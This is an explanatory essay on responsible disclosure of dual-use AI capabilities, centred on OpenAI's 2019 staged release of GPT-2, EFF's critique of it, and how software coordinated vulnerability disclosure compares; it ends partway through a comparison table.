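# Responsible disclosure of dual-use AI capabilities and the role of published risk analysis

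## What developers disclose about a dangerous capability, and to whom

Responsible disclosure of dual-use AI capabilities concerns what an AI developer tells other people, and when, once it believes one of its models could help someone cause serious harm. The developer usually learns of the danger first and knows the most about it, so everyone else depends on what it publishes, what it shares privately, and what tests it allows outsiders to run. The term comes from software security, where responsible disclosure, also called coordinated disclosure, means telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public.

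OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a text-writing model. OpenAI withheld the full version and released a much smaller one, calling this an experiment in responsible disclosure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, rejected the comparison to responsible disclosure and asked OpenAI to give academic researchers full access to the model. Critics made a similar complaint about Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In both cases, they said the company had issued a warning without providing the detailed risk analysis, or the access for vetted outsiders, that others would need to judge it.

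### Dual-use capabilities

A capability is dual-use when it can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. A model that writes fluent prose can draft a charity's appeal or a fraudulent message impersonating a bank. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders who repair them and attackers who exploit them. A model that designs proteins may help someone develop a vaccine or a pathogen.

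*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is an early survey of how criminals and states might abuse the technology. In it, Brundage, Avin and colleagues argued that AI is dual-use in the same sense as human intelligence, since some tasks that require intelligence are benign and others are not. They concluded that researchers may be unable to avoid work that others can use for harm, because many of the tasks worth automating are dual-use. A drone that delivers parcels, for example, may differ little from one that delivers explosives.

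Not everyone uses "dual-use" this way. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for passing early warnings from AI developers to the US government, notes that American export rules reserve the term for items with both commercial and military applications. The proposal borrows its definition from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which his successor has since revoked. The order's wording covered only dangerous capabilities, meaning high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, such as making it easier for non-experts to obtain chemical or biological weapons. Many of the 66 experts interviewed for the proposal independently complained that existing definitions are too vague. A company unsure of what counts may report everything for fear of liability, or report little for fear that legal protections will not cover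 it.

The broader sense of "dual-use", which covers capabilities with both beneficial and harmful uses, fits the disclosure problem better. If a capability had no good use, a developer could delete the model, which would mostly settle the argument over disclosure. Developers keep such models, and defenders may want to use them, because defenders can patch the same flaws that attackers could exploit.

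### The claim, the evidence, the analysis and the means

"Disclosing a capability" can mean any of four acts. Suppose a company has trained a model that finds security flaws in the software hospitals use for patient records.

| What the company can disclose | What this would be in the hospital example |
| --- | --- |
| The claim that the capability exists | A statement that the model finds serious flaws in hospital software |
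| The evidence for the claim | How many programs the company tested, how many flaws the model reported, how many of these a human expert confirmed, and how much help the model had |
| The analysis of the risk | Who might use such a model against hospitals, what else they would need, how bad the result would be, and how far they could get without it |
| The means to use the capability | The model itself, as a download or through a website, or the code and data for building another |

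The company can release any of these and withhold the others. It can announce the claim in a press release and publish nothing else, or publish the test results but not the model. It can give the health ministry a full risk analysis but leave out the test records, because they identify flaws that nobody has fixed yet. It can also post the model online without any claim, perhaps because nobody at the company has noticed what the model can do. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out that new capabilities sometimes emerge unexpectedly and stay undetected for a while.

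Claims, evidence and risk analysis cannot replace one another, and people most often skip the step from evidence to analysis. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A test score measures neither. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) lists some of the factors that determine whether a capability leads to actual damage: whether malicious people notice it, what skills and resources they need to use it, and whether it pays well enough for them to keep using it. A model might find forty flaws in hospital software, but its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do without it, might still be small if criminals already buy such flaws cheaply elsewhere. A risk analysis without evidence is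 still only a claim, because readers can check its reasoning but have to take its starting figures on trust.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also divide any release decision into content, timing and distribution (what goes out, when, and to whom). The four objects divide the content, and the company can choose a different date and different recipients for each. They also note that few laboratories always publish systems that others can run, and that papers often lack the models, data and source code needed for straightforward replication, frequently for practical or commercial reasons. A company's decision to withhold a model is therefore weak evidence that the model is dangerous.

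### Weights, interfaces and system cards

Using a language model chiefly requires its weights. These are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered approach to releasing models, treats the weights as central to the debate over openness because they hold what the model has learned. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight when its developer provides the complete weights, a full account of the architecture, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model processes) and enough code to run the model on any input.

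Publishing weights is irreversible. A hosting site can take a model down, which will stop many casual users, but Bengio and colleagues observe that a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or reposted. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor what happens next.

Interface access is the main alternative. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people send requests through a chat window or an API, which lets other software send requests and receive replies. The developer can then watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts. But an interface also makes it harder to establish what the model can do. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* describes the closed system as a hidden procedure in which one or more models and any number of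 processing steps turn input text into output text. A researcher who asks the hospital model for flaws and gets a poor answer may have found a limit of the model or run into a filter on top of it.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access to a model, from least to most open: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's own site, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. In a staged release, the developer publishes weaker versions first, watches how people use them, and then publishes stronger ones.

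A model's formal openness only partly determines who can use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between whether a component is available and whether people can use it in practice. They calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, on one's own hardware in early 2025 took at least eight specialised processors, costing about $200,000 before servers, and more at the model's original numerical precision. A university group could download that model for free and still be unable to test it. A closed model with an easy-to-use chat interface is accessible to people with very little technical skill, including some with bad intentions.

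Developers publish much of their evidence in system cards, which report a model's capabilities, the tests the developer ran and the safeguards it added. The older term "model card" refers to similar, often shorter documents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes both among the documents that could carry safety information to governments. A system card can contain claims about a capability, considerable evidence and some risk analysis. However, the developer chooses the tests and writes up the results, and readers without access to the model cannot rerun the tests, so a longer card doesn't necessarily let them check more.

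### Who has to decide what

The people who receive a warning have different decisions to make, and a disclosure that serves one group may be useless to the next.

Defenders need specific information early so that they can decide what to fix. In the example, they are the hospitals' security staff and the makers of the record software. For a biological capability, they would include the companies that synthesise DNA to order, which can screen their orders more strictly. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* states that defenders can finish in time only if malicious actors either do not yet know that the capability exists or cannot get access to a system that has it. After a public claim, the first condition no longer holds, and the defenders' head start depends on how long the developer, and every other developer with a similar model, can keep malicious actors from getting access.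 The proposal would therefore have whoever finds the capability report it privately, before any public announcement, through a coordinating office to those who can respond.

Policymakers deciding whether to act on advanced AI face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that moves early may entrench rules that do not work, but one that waits for proof may leave people exposed in the meantime. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, told *Politico* in 2024 that fear of advanced models was not enough for him to legislate on, and that he needed to know "what is the threat or the harm that we're trying to stop". He was asking for analysis of the threat more than for evidence of it. Kolt and colleagues argue that policymakers and outside experts cannot assess the risk for themselves without information on how developers build these systems, what risks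 they have found and what they have done about them.

Researchers first need to establish whether a developer's claim about a dangerous capability is true. In many fields they would repeat the experiment, but doing that from scratch here would mean training a comparable model. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, with costs growing about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Independent researchers therefore need either access to the developer's model or evidence detailed enough to scrutinize. Access to the public version may not be enough, because leading companies also have internal systems more capable than anything they sell.

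A rival developer must also choose whether to withhold its own model. It first has to find out whether its model can do the same thing, and a good description of the test helps with this more than a vivid description of the danger. Commercial pressure discourages this, because a firm that delays a release for further testing may lose customers to one that does not. Kolt and colleagues suggest a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers that contribute safety information receive it, and what they receive covers risks and safeguards but not commercially sensitive details of how a model was built. Rivals' decisions affect everyone else on the list. If another company is about to publish an equivalent model, the first company's restraint gives the hospitals a few extra months at most, though that may be enough to repair the worst flaws.

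The public's decisions are more diffuse: how worried to be, whether to trust the company, which precautions to take against a forged voice or a convincing email, and what to ask of elected representatives. Neither of the two reporting schemes described here helps much with these. Kolt and colleagues name governments, developers and independent experts as recipients, and *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* deliberately puts public knowledge last. There are sound security reasons for this order, but it means that people with no other source of information may get the claim and little else.

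### The bare warning

The charge against OpenAI and Anthropic raises two separate questions. The first is whether a bare warning, meaning a claim backed by little or no evidence, analysis or access, leaves other people unable to evaluate the risk. The second is what the developer owes them if it does.

Whether people can act on a warning depends largely on who they are and what they have been told. A software maker that has received a private report of the flaw in its own product can start fixing it without any view on how dangerous the model is overall, but a legislator who has read only the press release can do little. A company can also publish a warning without supporting evidence if it has briefed a government agency privately and let it run tests. The public then has to judge whether the agency is competent and independent, rather than whether the capability is real, which is easier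 for some people and harder for others.

Inability alone does not oblige the developer to publish everything. Some evidence would help an attacker as much as a sceptic, and companies have ordinary reasons, such as trade secrets, for keeping parts of their work private. But Whittlestone and Ovadya worry that laboratories could use misuse as an excuse for keeping research advances to themselves, and a company's word is not enough to rule this out. The case for withholding differs among the four objects. The hospital company has an obvious reason to withhold the weights, and a fairly good one to withhold the list of unrepaired flaws. Neither reason applies to the number of flaws that experts confirmed, or to an account of which attackers the company has in mind and what they could already do without its model, so the company needs a separate argument for withholding those.

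## The GPT-2 announcement and the case against warning without evidence

### What OpenAI released in February 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI described GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights). OpenAI had trained it on the text of eight million web pages, only to predict the next word. Given an opening sentence or two, the model could continue for a page or more in roughly the same style, though OpenAI said it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. On topics that were common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half the samples were reasonable. Its failures included descriptions of fires burning under water.

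OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text and the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (first reported as 117 million). It withheld the three larger versions, the training code and the dataset because, it said, people might use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed four kinds of misuse: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing messages.

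OpenAI called its decision to withhold GPT-2 an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected AI researchers to need rules about publication eventually, as biologists and computer security researchers already did, and it hoped GPT-2 would serve as a case study. OpenAI knew that other groups could rebuild the model, but believed that withholding it would keep the number of such groups small at first and leave more time for discussion.

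*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral study, gives a fuller account of the motives, drawing on 42 interviews with people in AI research. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, told him that colleagues had spent part of 2018 trying out the model, and that some had advised against releasing it before the American midterm elections that November. Cameron said the decision was also partly symbolic. AI was progressing quickly, and he thought that if laboratories did not start changing their publication habits while the stakes were low, they would not be ready to do so when it mattered. In January 2019, a Google team had mentioned writing long, realistic articles as an exciting use for a related design, and Cameron wanted OpenAI to frame the subject before other companies did.

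EFF reported that OpenAI let a few journalists use the full model before the GPT-2 announcement, and that the coverage that followed included headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse".

### EFF's argument

EFF did not say whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model. It objected to how OpenAI had gone about it, and part of that objection concerned the comparison with computer security, which is a separate matter. The rest of its argument can be laid out in five steps:

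1. OpenAI listed dangers without publishing a rigorous assessment of them.
2. Without an assessment or access to the model, independent researchers could neither study the dangers nor look for ways to reduce them.
3. Powerful actors could rebuild the model anyway.
4. The warning had costs of its own: it fed exaggerated press coverage, weakened the norm of open publication and risked concentrating research in a few large companies.
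5. OpenAI therefore owed the public a detailed analysis, and owed academic researchers access to the full model.

The conclusion also depends on an assumption EFF did not spell out, that OpenAI could give academics the model without it reaching the people OpenAI was worried about. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, described this as a trade-off, since every additional partner makes a leak or a hack more likely. OpenAI had no partners to announce in February, and the added risk is a reason to choose partners carefully but not much of a reason to have none.

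### A list of dangers

EFF was right that OpenAI had published no risk assessment. OpenAI named four harms but said very little about who would cause them, how much GPT-2 would help them, or how using the model compared with hiring people to write the same material.

OpenAI did publish evidence of GPT-2's capability, including scores on standard language tests and samples that it acknowledged picking by hand. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6, compared with a previous record of 99 and a human score between about 1 and 2. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A reader could reasonably conclude that GPT-2 followed a long passage much better than earlier models had, but nobody could use that score to estimate how many voters a disinformation campaign would deceive.

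Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought critics were ignoring what OpenAI's staff had already written. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, pointed out that the 2018 malicious-use survey's lead author now worked at OpenAI and had been heavily involved in the release decision. His point counters the suggestion that OpenAI had not thought about misuse, but the survey is no substitute for the missing assessment, because it covered AI in general and came out a year before the announcement.

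Shevlane's interviews suggest that OpenAI had no finished assessment to publish. Cameron recalled staff asking one another whether they should worry about "deep fakes for text", and said that people were generally "pretty confused, including us". OpenAI could still have published the questions it had been unable to answer, which would have given outside researchers a place to start, but in February it did little of this beyond admitting in general terms that it was unsure.

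Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, co-wrote the announcement. He later said that anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now has a big problem, because it is uncertain how severe the effects of those risks will be (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### Working without the full model

EFF claimed that OpenAI's approach "blocks independent researchers from studying the risks". That was too strong. OpenAI had released the paper and the small model, and outsiders got a fair amount done with these and with models of their own. Solaiman and colleagues described several such projects:

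- Gehrmann and colleagues built GLTR, a tool that highlights statistical signs of machine writing, such as unexpected words. With its help, untrained readers' accuracy at spotting synthetic text rose from 54% to 72%.
- Adelani and colleagues took the smallest GPT-2, trained it further on online reviews, and found that it could write fake ones that convinced people. They then tested how well software could catch them, and reached 97% accuracy at best.
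- Zellers and colleagues, at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, trained their own generator of fake news, GROVER, and used it to study detection.

But the small model was a poor guide to the large one. Solaiman and colleagues tested a simple detector based on the frequency of words and word pairs. It identified the smallest model's text with 88% accuracy and the largest model's with 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. They also found that a detector trained on a smaller model's output did worse on text from a larger one. A researcher who had only the February release could therefore study synthetic text, but would probably have concluded that GPT-2's writing was easier to detect than it was. So EFF's complaint holds for the larger model, the one OpenAI had warned about.

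Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate of Brown University, made a related complaint in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He argued that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for detecting text they had written, so withholding them slowed countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

### Rebuilding GPT-2

The day after the announcement, Howard estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2. The model had about ten times as many parameters as its predecessor, which OpenAI had trained in a month on eight graphics processors. Training GPT-2 in a month would therefore take about eighty processors, which would cost roughly $50,000 to rent. He doubled this figure to allow for trial and error. Alternatively, someone could buy eight processors and a machine to hold them for about $20,000 and finish in ten months. Shevlane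 later put the computing cost at between $25,000 and $50,000, and noted that a team at Google's cloud service was keen to help replication projects for free.

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his version, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. That August, Cohen and Aaron Gokaslan, another student at Brown, released the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model so that others could build on it. In *OpenGPT-2*, a post about the project written with colleagues, they observed that OpenAI's strategy depended on such models being difficult to replicate. Shevlane estimates that restraint by OpenAI and the laboratories that followed its example delayed a malicious person's ability to download a comparable model by about four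 to seven months. He calls this a partial success.

The cost of training GPT-2 has since fallen a long way. Willison (2024) reports that by May 2024, a program by Andrej Karpathy could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in ninety minutes for $20.

Nobody in the dispute seriously denied that powerful actors could rebuild the model. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the online AI magazine The Gradient, but he expected a public copy within a few months. He conceded that large corporations and governments, which were among the groups with the most to gain from the model, could easily pay for their own. Solaiman and colleagues likewise concluded that the staged release mainly affected people with low or moderate skills and resources.

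EFF's argument has a tension in it. If rebuilding GPT-2 was cheap, researchers weren't really shut out, but if it was expensive, withholding the model kept it from many people who might have misused it. The argument holds only if a government could easily afford to rebuild the model and most university groups could not, which the estimates suggest was the case. Howard concluded from his own figures that the most serious threat was a foreign power with $100,000 to spend on an election, and that the people shut out were the small organisations that might have helped to defend against it.

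### Buying time

EFF also argued that no amount of waiting would lessen the risks, because powerful institutions would reproduce the research in the meantime while the public remained poorly informed.

Howard disagreed. He wrote that releasing such a model without warning would leave everyone unprepared, and that a couple of months' notice would at least give people time to discuss what to do. He also thought a demonstration could get attention that argument could not, since he had been warning about language models for a while but most people took notice only when OpenAI showed what one could do. On this view, a warning can be useful before anyone has proved that the danger is real.

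Zelikman argued for waiting with a more detailed account of the harm. He was most worried about astroturfing, or faking popular support. People who had flooded an American regulator with fake comments on internet policy had given themselves away by using nearly the same wording each time. Human writers could vary the wording, but they were slow and expensive. A model like GPT-2 could produce varied text cheaply. He then considered how the public might adapt, and disliked every option. Websites could verify every user's identity, which would end anonymous discussion. People could listen only to those they already trusted, which would formalise echo chambers. They could write at greater length than a model could manage, but few people want to write an essay for every comment, and better models would match that length. His essay is closer to a risk analysis than anything in OpenAI's announcement,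 although he had no measurements.

Howard seems right that delay could help, but only if defenders have something to work with in the meantime. In February, the detection researchers had no large collection of text from the full model. OpenAI published one in May, with about 250,000 samples from each of the four model sizes at each of two settings. Publishing text reveals far less than publishing weights, since nobody can use a fixed set of samples to write new propaganda on demand. OpenAI could apparently have released the samples with the original warning, which would have given these researchers nearly three more months to work without giving anyone else the model.

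### What the warning cost

Press coverage exaggerated OpenAI's announcement, which did not contain the words "too dangerous to release". The Next Web used the phrase in a November 2019 headline, *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* EFF blamed OpenAI for letting journalists use the model without arranging for them to discuss it with experts inside and outside the field.

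The publicity also reached people who wanted to cause trouble. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and found some users discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which they attributed to the media attention that followed the announcement. The users showed little understanding of machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May, so the harm was probably slight. But it came from the warning itself, since these people did not have the full model.

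EFF's fear that open publication would suffer is harder to assess. Google had released BERT, a comparable language model, in full less than six months earlier, and most researchers in the field expected such openness. EFF argued that companies already had commercial reasons to withhold data and code, and that only the social expectation of openness pushed them to share. After the announcement, several groups became more cautious. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, decided not to release some of its own, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI considered this progress on coordination, though EFF would presumably see it as the damage it had predicted.

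OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an interface it controlled. Of the three new publication schemes that Shevlane studied, this one departed furthest from ordinary scientific practice. The GPT-2 warning is probably not to blame for much of the later concentration of AI research, because models were becoming more expensive to train, which would have favoured large companies without the warning.

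Despite these drawbacks, the staged release of GPT-2 gave researchers practice in deciding how to release a model, and Zelikman argued that they should practise on models whose release would do limited damage. MIT Technology Review found some support for this view among people who had doubts about the GPT-2 decision. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release had not been particularly useful because others could easily replicate the work, but she thought it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intent but questioned the fanfare around the announcement.

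### The staged release

In February, OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, it committed to a staged release of the four versions.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the model released | What OpenAI published with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples from all four sizes, part of the training text and a simple detector |
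| August | 774 million | A first report on social impacts and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

The May update also listed the factors behind the decision, including how easily people could use each model size, how soon others might replicate it, and what evidence there was of real use. OpenAI judged the misuse risk of the 355-million-parameter model to be substantially lower than that of the full model, but gave no figures for either risk and said it was still uncertain about some of the factors.

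OpenAI also began to share the larger models privately with four partner institutions. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still detect the model's text after someone had trained it further.

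This was much less than the general academic access that EFF had asked for. OpenAI negotiated each agreement separately. Under the standard terms, a partner could use the model only for approved purposes, had to report on its work every four weeks, and had to submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. Publication required OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as a safety ground. Zelikman, who supported withholding the model from the public, had also wanted non-profit institutions to have it under contract for defined research. EFF and Zelikman were therefore closer on this point than their titles suggest, and OpenAI could have offered such access in February without much weakening its own position.

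### How credible people found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain ran the most informative of the partner studies. In their early work, a person picked the model's best news stories before readers saw them, as a propagandist might. In one group of readers, 72% judged the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI said that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

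The follow-up study did not use a human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all continuing the first sentence of a *New York Times* report about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar unwanted text. Kreps and McCain then recruited 200 people online for each model, showed each person one story, and asked how believable, accurate and clear it was. They combined the answers into a credibility score from 1 to 10.

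| Parameters | Average credibility score |
| --- | --- |
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The smallest of these models scored significantly lower than the other two, whose scores were statistically indistinguishable. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away. One complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. None of the readers suggested that a machine had written the text.

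These measurements are useful but narrow. Every story had the same subject and opening sentence, and people who find an article credible in a survey may not share it or change their minds. The sample was also better educated than the American public, so Kreps and McCain thought the scores might be too low.

In November, OpenAI said that the small gain from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made it more inclined to publish the full model. This argument from marginal risk was fair by then, because the smaller model and the Brown students' copy of the larger one were already public. However, OpenAI was comparing the full model with one it had itself released three months earlier. If staged release generally works this way, with each release becoming the baseline for the next, a developer can find every increase in risk small even when the total increase is large.

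### Detection and observed misuse

By November, OpenAI had built a detector from RoBERTa, another language model, that identified the full GPT-2's text with about 95% accuracy. Half of the test set was real web pages and half was machine-written samples, so the figure overstates how well the detector would work where synthetic text is rare. Suppose that 1% of a million posts on a website are synthetic and the detector is wrong 5% of the time on both kinds of post. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 synthetic posts but also flag 49,500 human-written ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI said that 95% was too low for the detector to work on its own, and had estimated in August that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy.

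The Middlebury researchers examined a harder case by training versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist-Leninist and anarchist writing. Each version quickly picked up the vocabulary and themes of its source. GROVER's detector missed most of the output, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so if it flagged even one or two per cent of a group's posts, an analyst would have reason to suspect a language model. The detection test was small, and the team had not yet tested whether the propaganda would persuade anyone. They had shown that the misuse was technically possible, which OpenAI had only conjectured in February.

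OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of actual misuse. Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential attackers into three groups: people with few skills, people able to build something like a spam tool, and well-resourced organisations such as those working for governments. Public forums provided some evidence about the first two groups. A few users discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the monitors saw nobody writing code for it. State-backed groups do not plan in public, and OpenAI said it could not devote significant resources to tracking them, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The search was therefore weakest for the attackers Howard considered most dangerous, and everyone agreed that the delay would not stop them.

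With this work, OpenAI had answered much of EFF's complaint that it had listed dangers without assessing them. Readers now had a description of the likely attackers, some measurements and a statement of what the monitoring could miss, most of it published between six and nine months after the warning. Solaiman and colleagues also suggested comparing the time and expertise people need to produce text of a given quality with and without a model, which would now be called an uplift study, but they reported no such experiment. This was an important omission, because without that comparison nobody could say how much GPT-2 added to what a group of paid writers could already do.

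The work did not resolve the complaint about access for most academics, who still had to wait for each public release. OpenAI did not dispute that well-funded groups could rebuild the model, and by November it was citing this as a reason to publish, since withholding it could no longer keep the capability from anyone determined to have it.

### Other withheld generators

GROVER, revealed in May 2019, shows that a laboratory could withhold a model and still give outsiders more information than OpenAI had. Zellers and colleagues also held back the largest versions at first, but they carried out detailed threat modelling, discussed it with other researchers and gave some of them early access. They differed from OpenAI on the risk too. Their largest model could recognise text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy, and they argued that this was a reason to release large generators, because defenders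 could use them as detectors. Solaiman and colleagues replied that such defences are imperfect and that releasing a generator also makes misuse possible.

Companies later made similar announcements about speech and video. In June 2023, Meta presented Voicebox, a speech generator that could imitate a voice from a short recording, and withheld the model and code, citing the risk of misuse. It published a research paper and audio samples, and described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's output from real speech. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers presented VASA-1, which turned a single photograph and an audio clip into a video of the person talking. They published a paper and demonstration videos, but said they had no plans to release an interactive demo, an API or further technical details until they were certain that people would use the technology responsibly. In both cases outsiders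 could inspect examples the company had chosen, as they could with GPT-2 in February 2019, but unlike with GPT-2, they did not get a smaller version of the model to test.

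## How far software vulnerability disclosure is a model for AI

Computer security researchers have argued for decades about how to publish knowledge that attackers could use, and they developed a practice called coordinated disclosure. Whether it would also suit AI depends on why it works for software.

### From private report to public notice

Suppose a security researcher discovers a flaw in hospital record software that lets strangers read patient files. She reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company checks the report, decides how urgent it is, and writes and tests a repair, usually an update called a patch. The public then learns about the flaw and the patch, and hospitals install the update. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, divides this process into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation,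 public awareness and deployment. If the researcher cannot reach the company, a third party can pass on the report, as the centre has done since 1988. The centre's *CERT Guide to CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) advises caution because knowledge of a flaw can help attackers if the people running the software have no way to fix it.

A software maker may be slow to act on a private report, so some researchers set a deadline after which they publish it. Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker releases a fix within that time, the team publishes its report 30 days after the release. Otherwise, it publishes at the deadline.

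In 2025, the team began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces that it has done so and gives the deadline. Willis (2025), who announced the trial, explained that one company's fix often has to be added to other companies' products before it reaches users, and that users are not safe until they install the update. From the early announcement, outsiders learn little more than that a flaw exists and when they will be able to read the full technical report, which the maker already has.

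### EFF's objection to the comparison

Coordinated disclosure relies on four conditions. Someone has to be responsible for the flawed product and able to change it. A repair has to be possible, because otherwise advance notice helps the maker very little. The delay has to be limited, so the maker cannot bury the report. The details have to become public eventually, so users can judge their exposure and other programmers can avoid the same mistake.

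EFF argued that GPT-2 met none of these conditions. OpenAI had no vendor to notify, because the weakness was in society rather than in a product. No patch could remove it, so people would have to detect convincing machine-written text or otherwise manage its effects. EFF also denied that withholding the model for any finite period would reduce the danger, and pointed out that OpenAI had given no date or plan for a final release. It concluded that OpenAI was using a term of art to justify withholding research.

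This was largely right in February 2019, though some companies were closer to being a vendor than EFF suggested. Social media companies ran many of the places where fake posts would appear, so although they had not created the weakness, they could have acted on a private warning much as a software maker does. OpenAI published the full model nine months later, but it had not committed to a date in advance, so nobody could plan around one.

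The roles also differed. In computer security, the researcher usually sets a deadline for the company whose software is flawed. OpenAI had identified the danger, owned the model and decided how long to wait, and no outsider could hold it to a timetable.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

EFF thought the public had to know about the weakness because it was in society. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, drew nearly the opposite lesson. If a weakness is hard to repair, publicizing it helps defenders less but may help attackers just as much.

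Shevlane and Dafoe found that supporters of open publication relied heavily on ideas from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped to rebuild GPT-2, told them that delays in software disclosure often last only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for waiting several. GROVER's developers argued that malicious people could easily build their own generator and that studying an attack helps to prepare defences. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that such arguments often hold for software flaws, but thought that researchers had to show they also held for AI.

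Their framework compares how much an item of knowledge helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Two factors determine what attackers gain:

- Counterfactual possession is the chance that attackers would get the knowledge without the publication. They might discover it themselves, learn it from other attackers, or read it when another research group publishes it.
- Absorption and application capacity covers whether attackers would notice and understand the research, how much else they would need, and whether they could turn defensive knowledge into a better attack.

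The same two factors apply to defenders, who may already know about the problem or be unable to use the research. Three more determine whether the knowledge leads to protection:

- Resources for solution-finding means how many more people or organisations would work on a defence after the disclosure.
- Availability of effective solutions depends on whether a fairly superficial change could remove the weakness, whether defenders can detect the attack and whether detecting it is enough, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence.
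- Difficulty or cost of propagating a solution depends on whether one organisation can impose it centrally or many people have to act, and on how readily they would adopt it.

Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what a laboratory releases. A scientific insight mostly helps capable researchers who were close to finding it themselves. Code helps people who could not have written it from the paper, and weights help people who cannot afford to train the model. A laboratory can therefore have good reason to publish one of these and withhold another.

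Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude one part of counterfactual possession, the likelihood that another group will soon publish the same work. They would have researchers ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every laboratory could justify publishing by saying that another was about to. OpenAI went against this rule in November 2019, when it cited other people's copies of GPT-2 as a reason to release its own. The rule makes sense for setting a field's norms, but defenders still need to know when other groups are likely to catch up, because that determines how long they have to prepare.

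Examples from other fields show how much depends on whether a fix exists and can spread. In 2003, a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, because the only complete remedy was to replace the lock systems building by building. Nuclear research is a more extreme case, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping anyone build a better shelter.

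### Four capabilities compared

Shevlane and Dafoe applied their framework to synthetic text and cloned voices. Their discussion of software flaws and pathogen research suggests how the framework would apply to models that find such flaws or design biological molecules.

| Factor | Persuasive text | Cloned voices | Finding software flaws | Biological design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Some governments could build it; smaller groups would find this harder | Criminals had used it by 2019 | Skilled attackers already find flaws, but a model can find more of them | Probably few could discover it alone |
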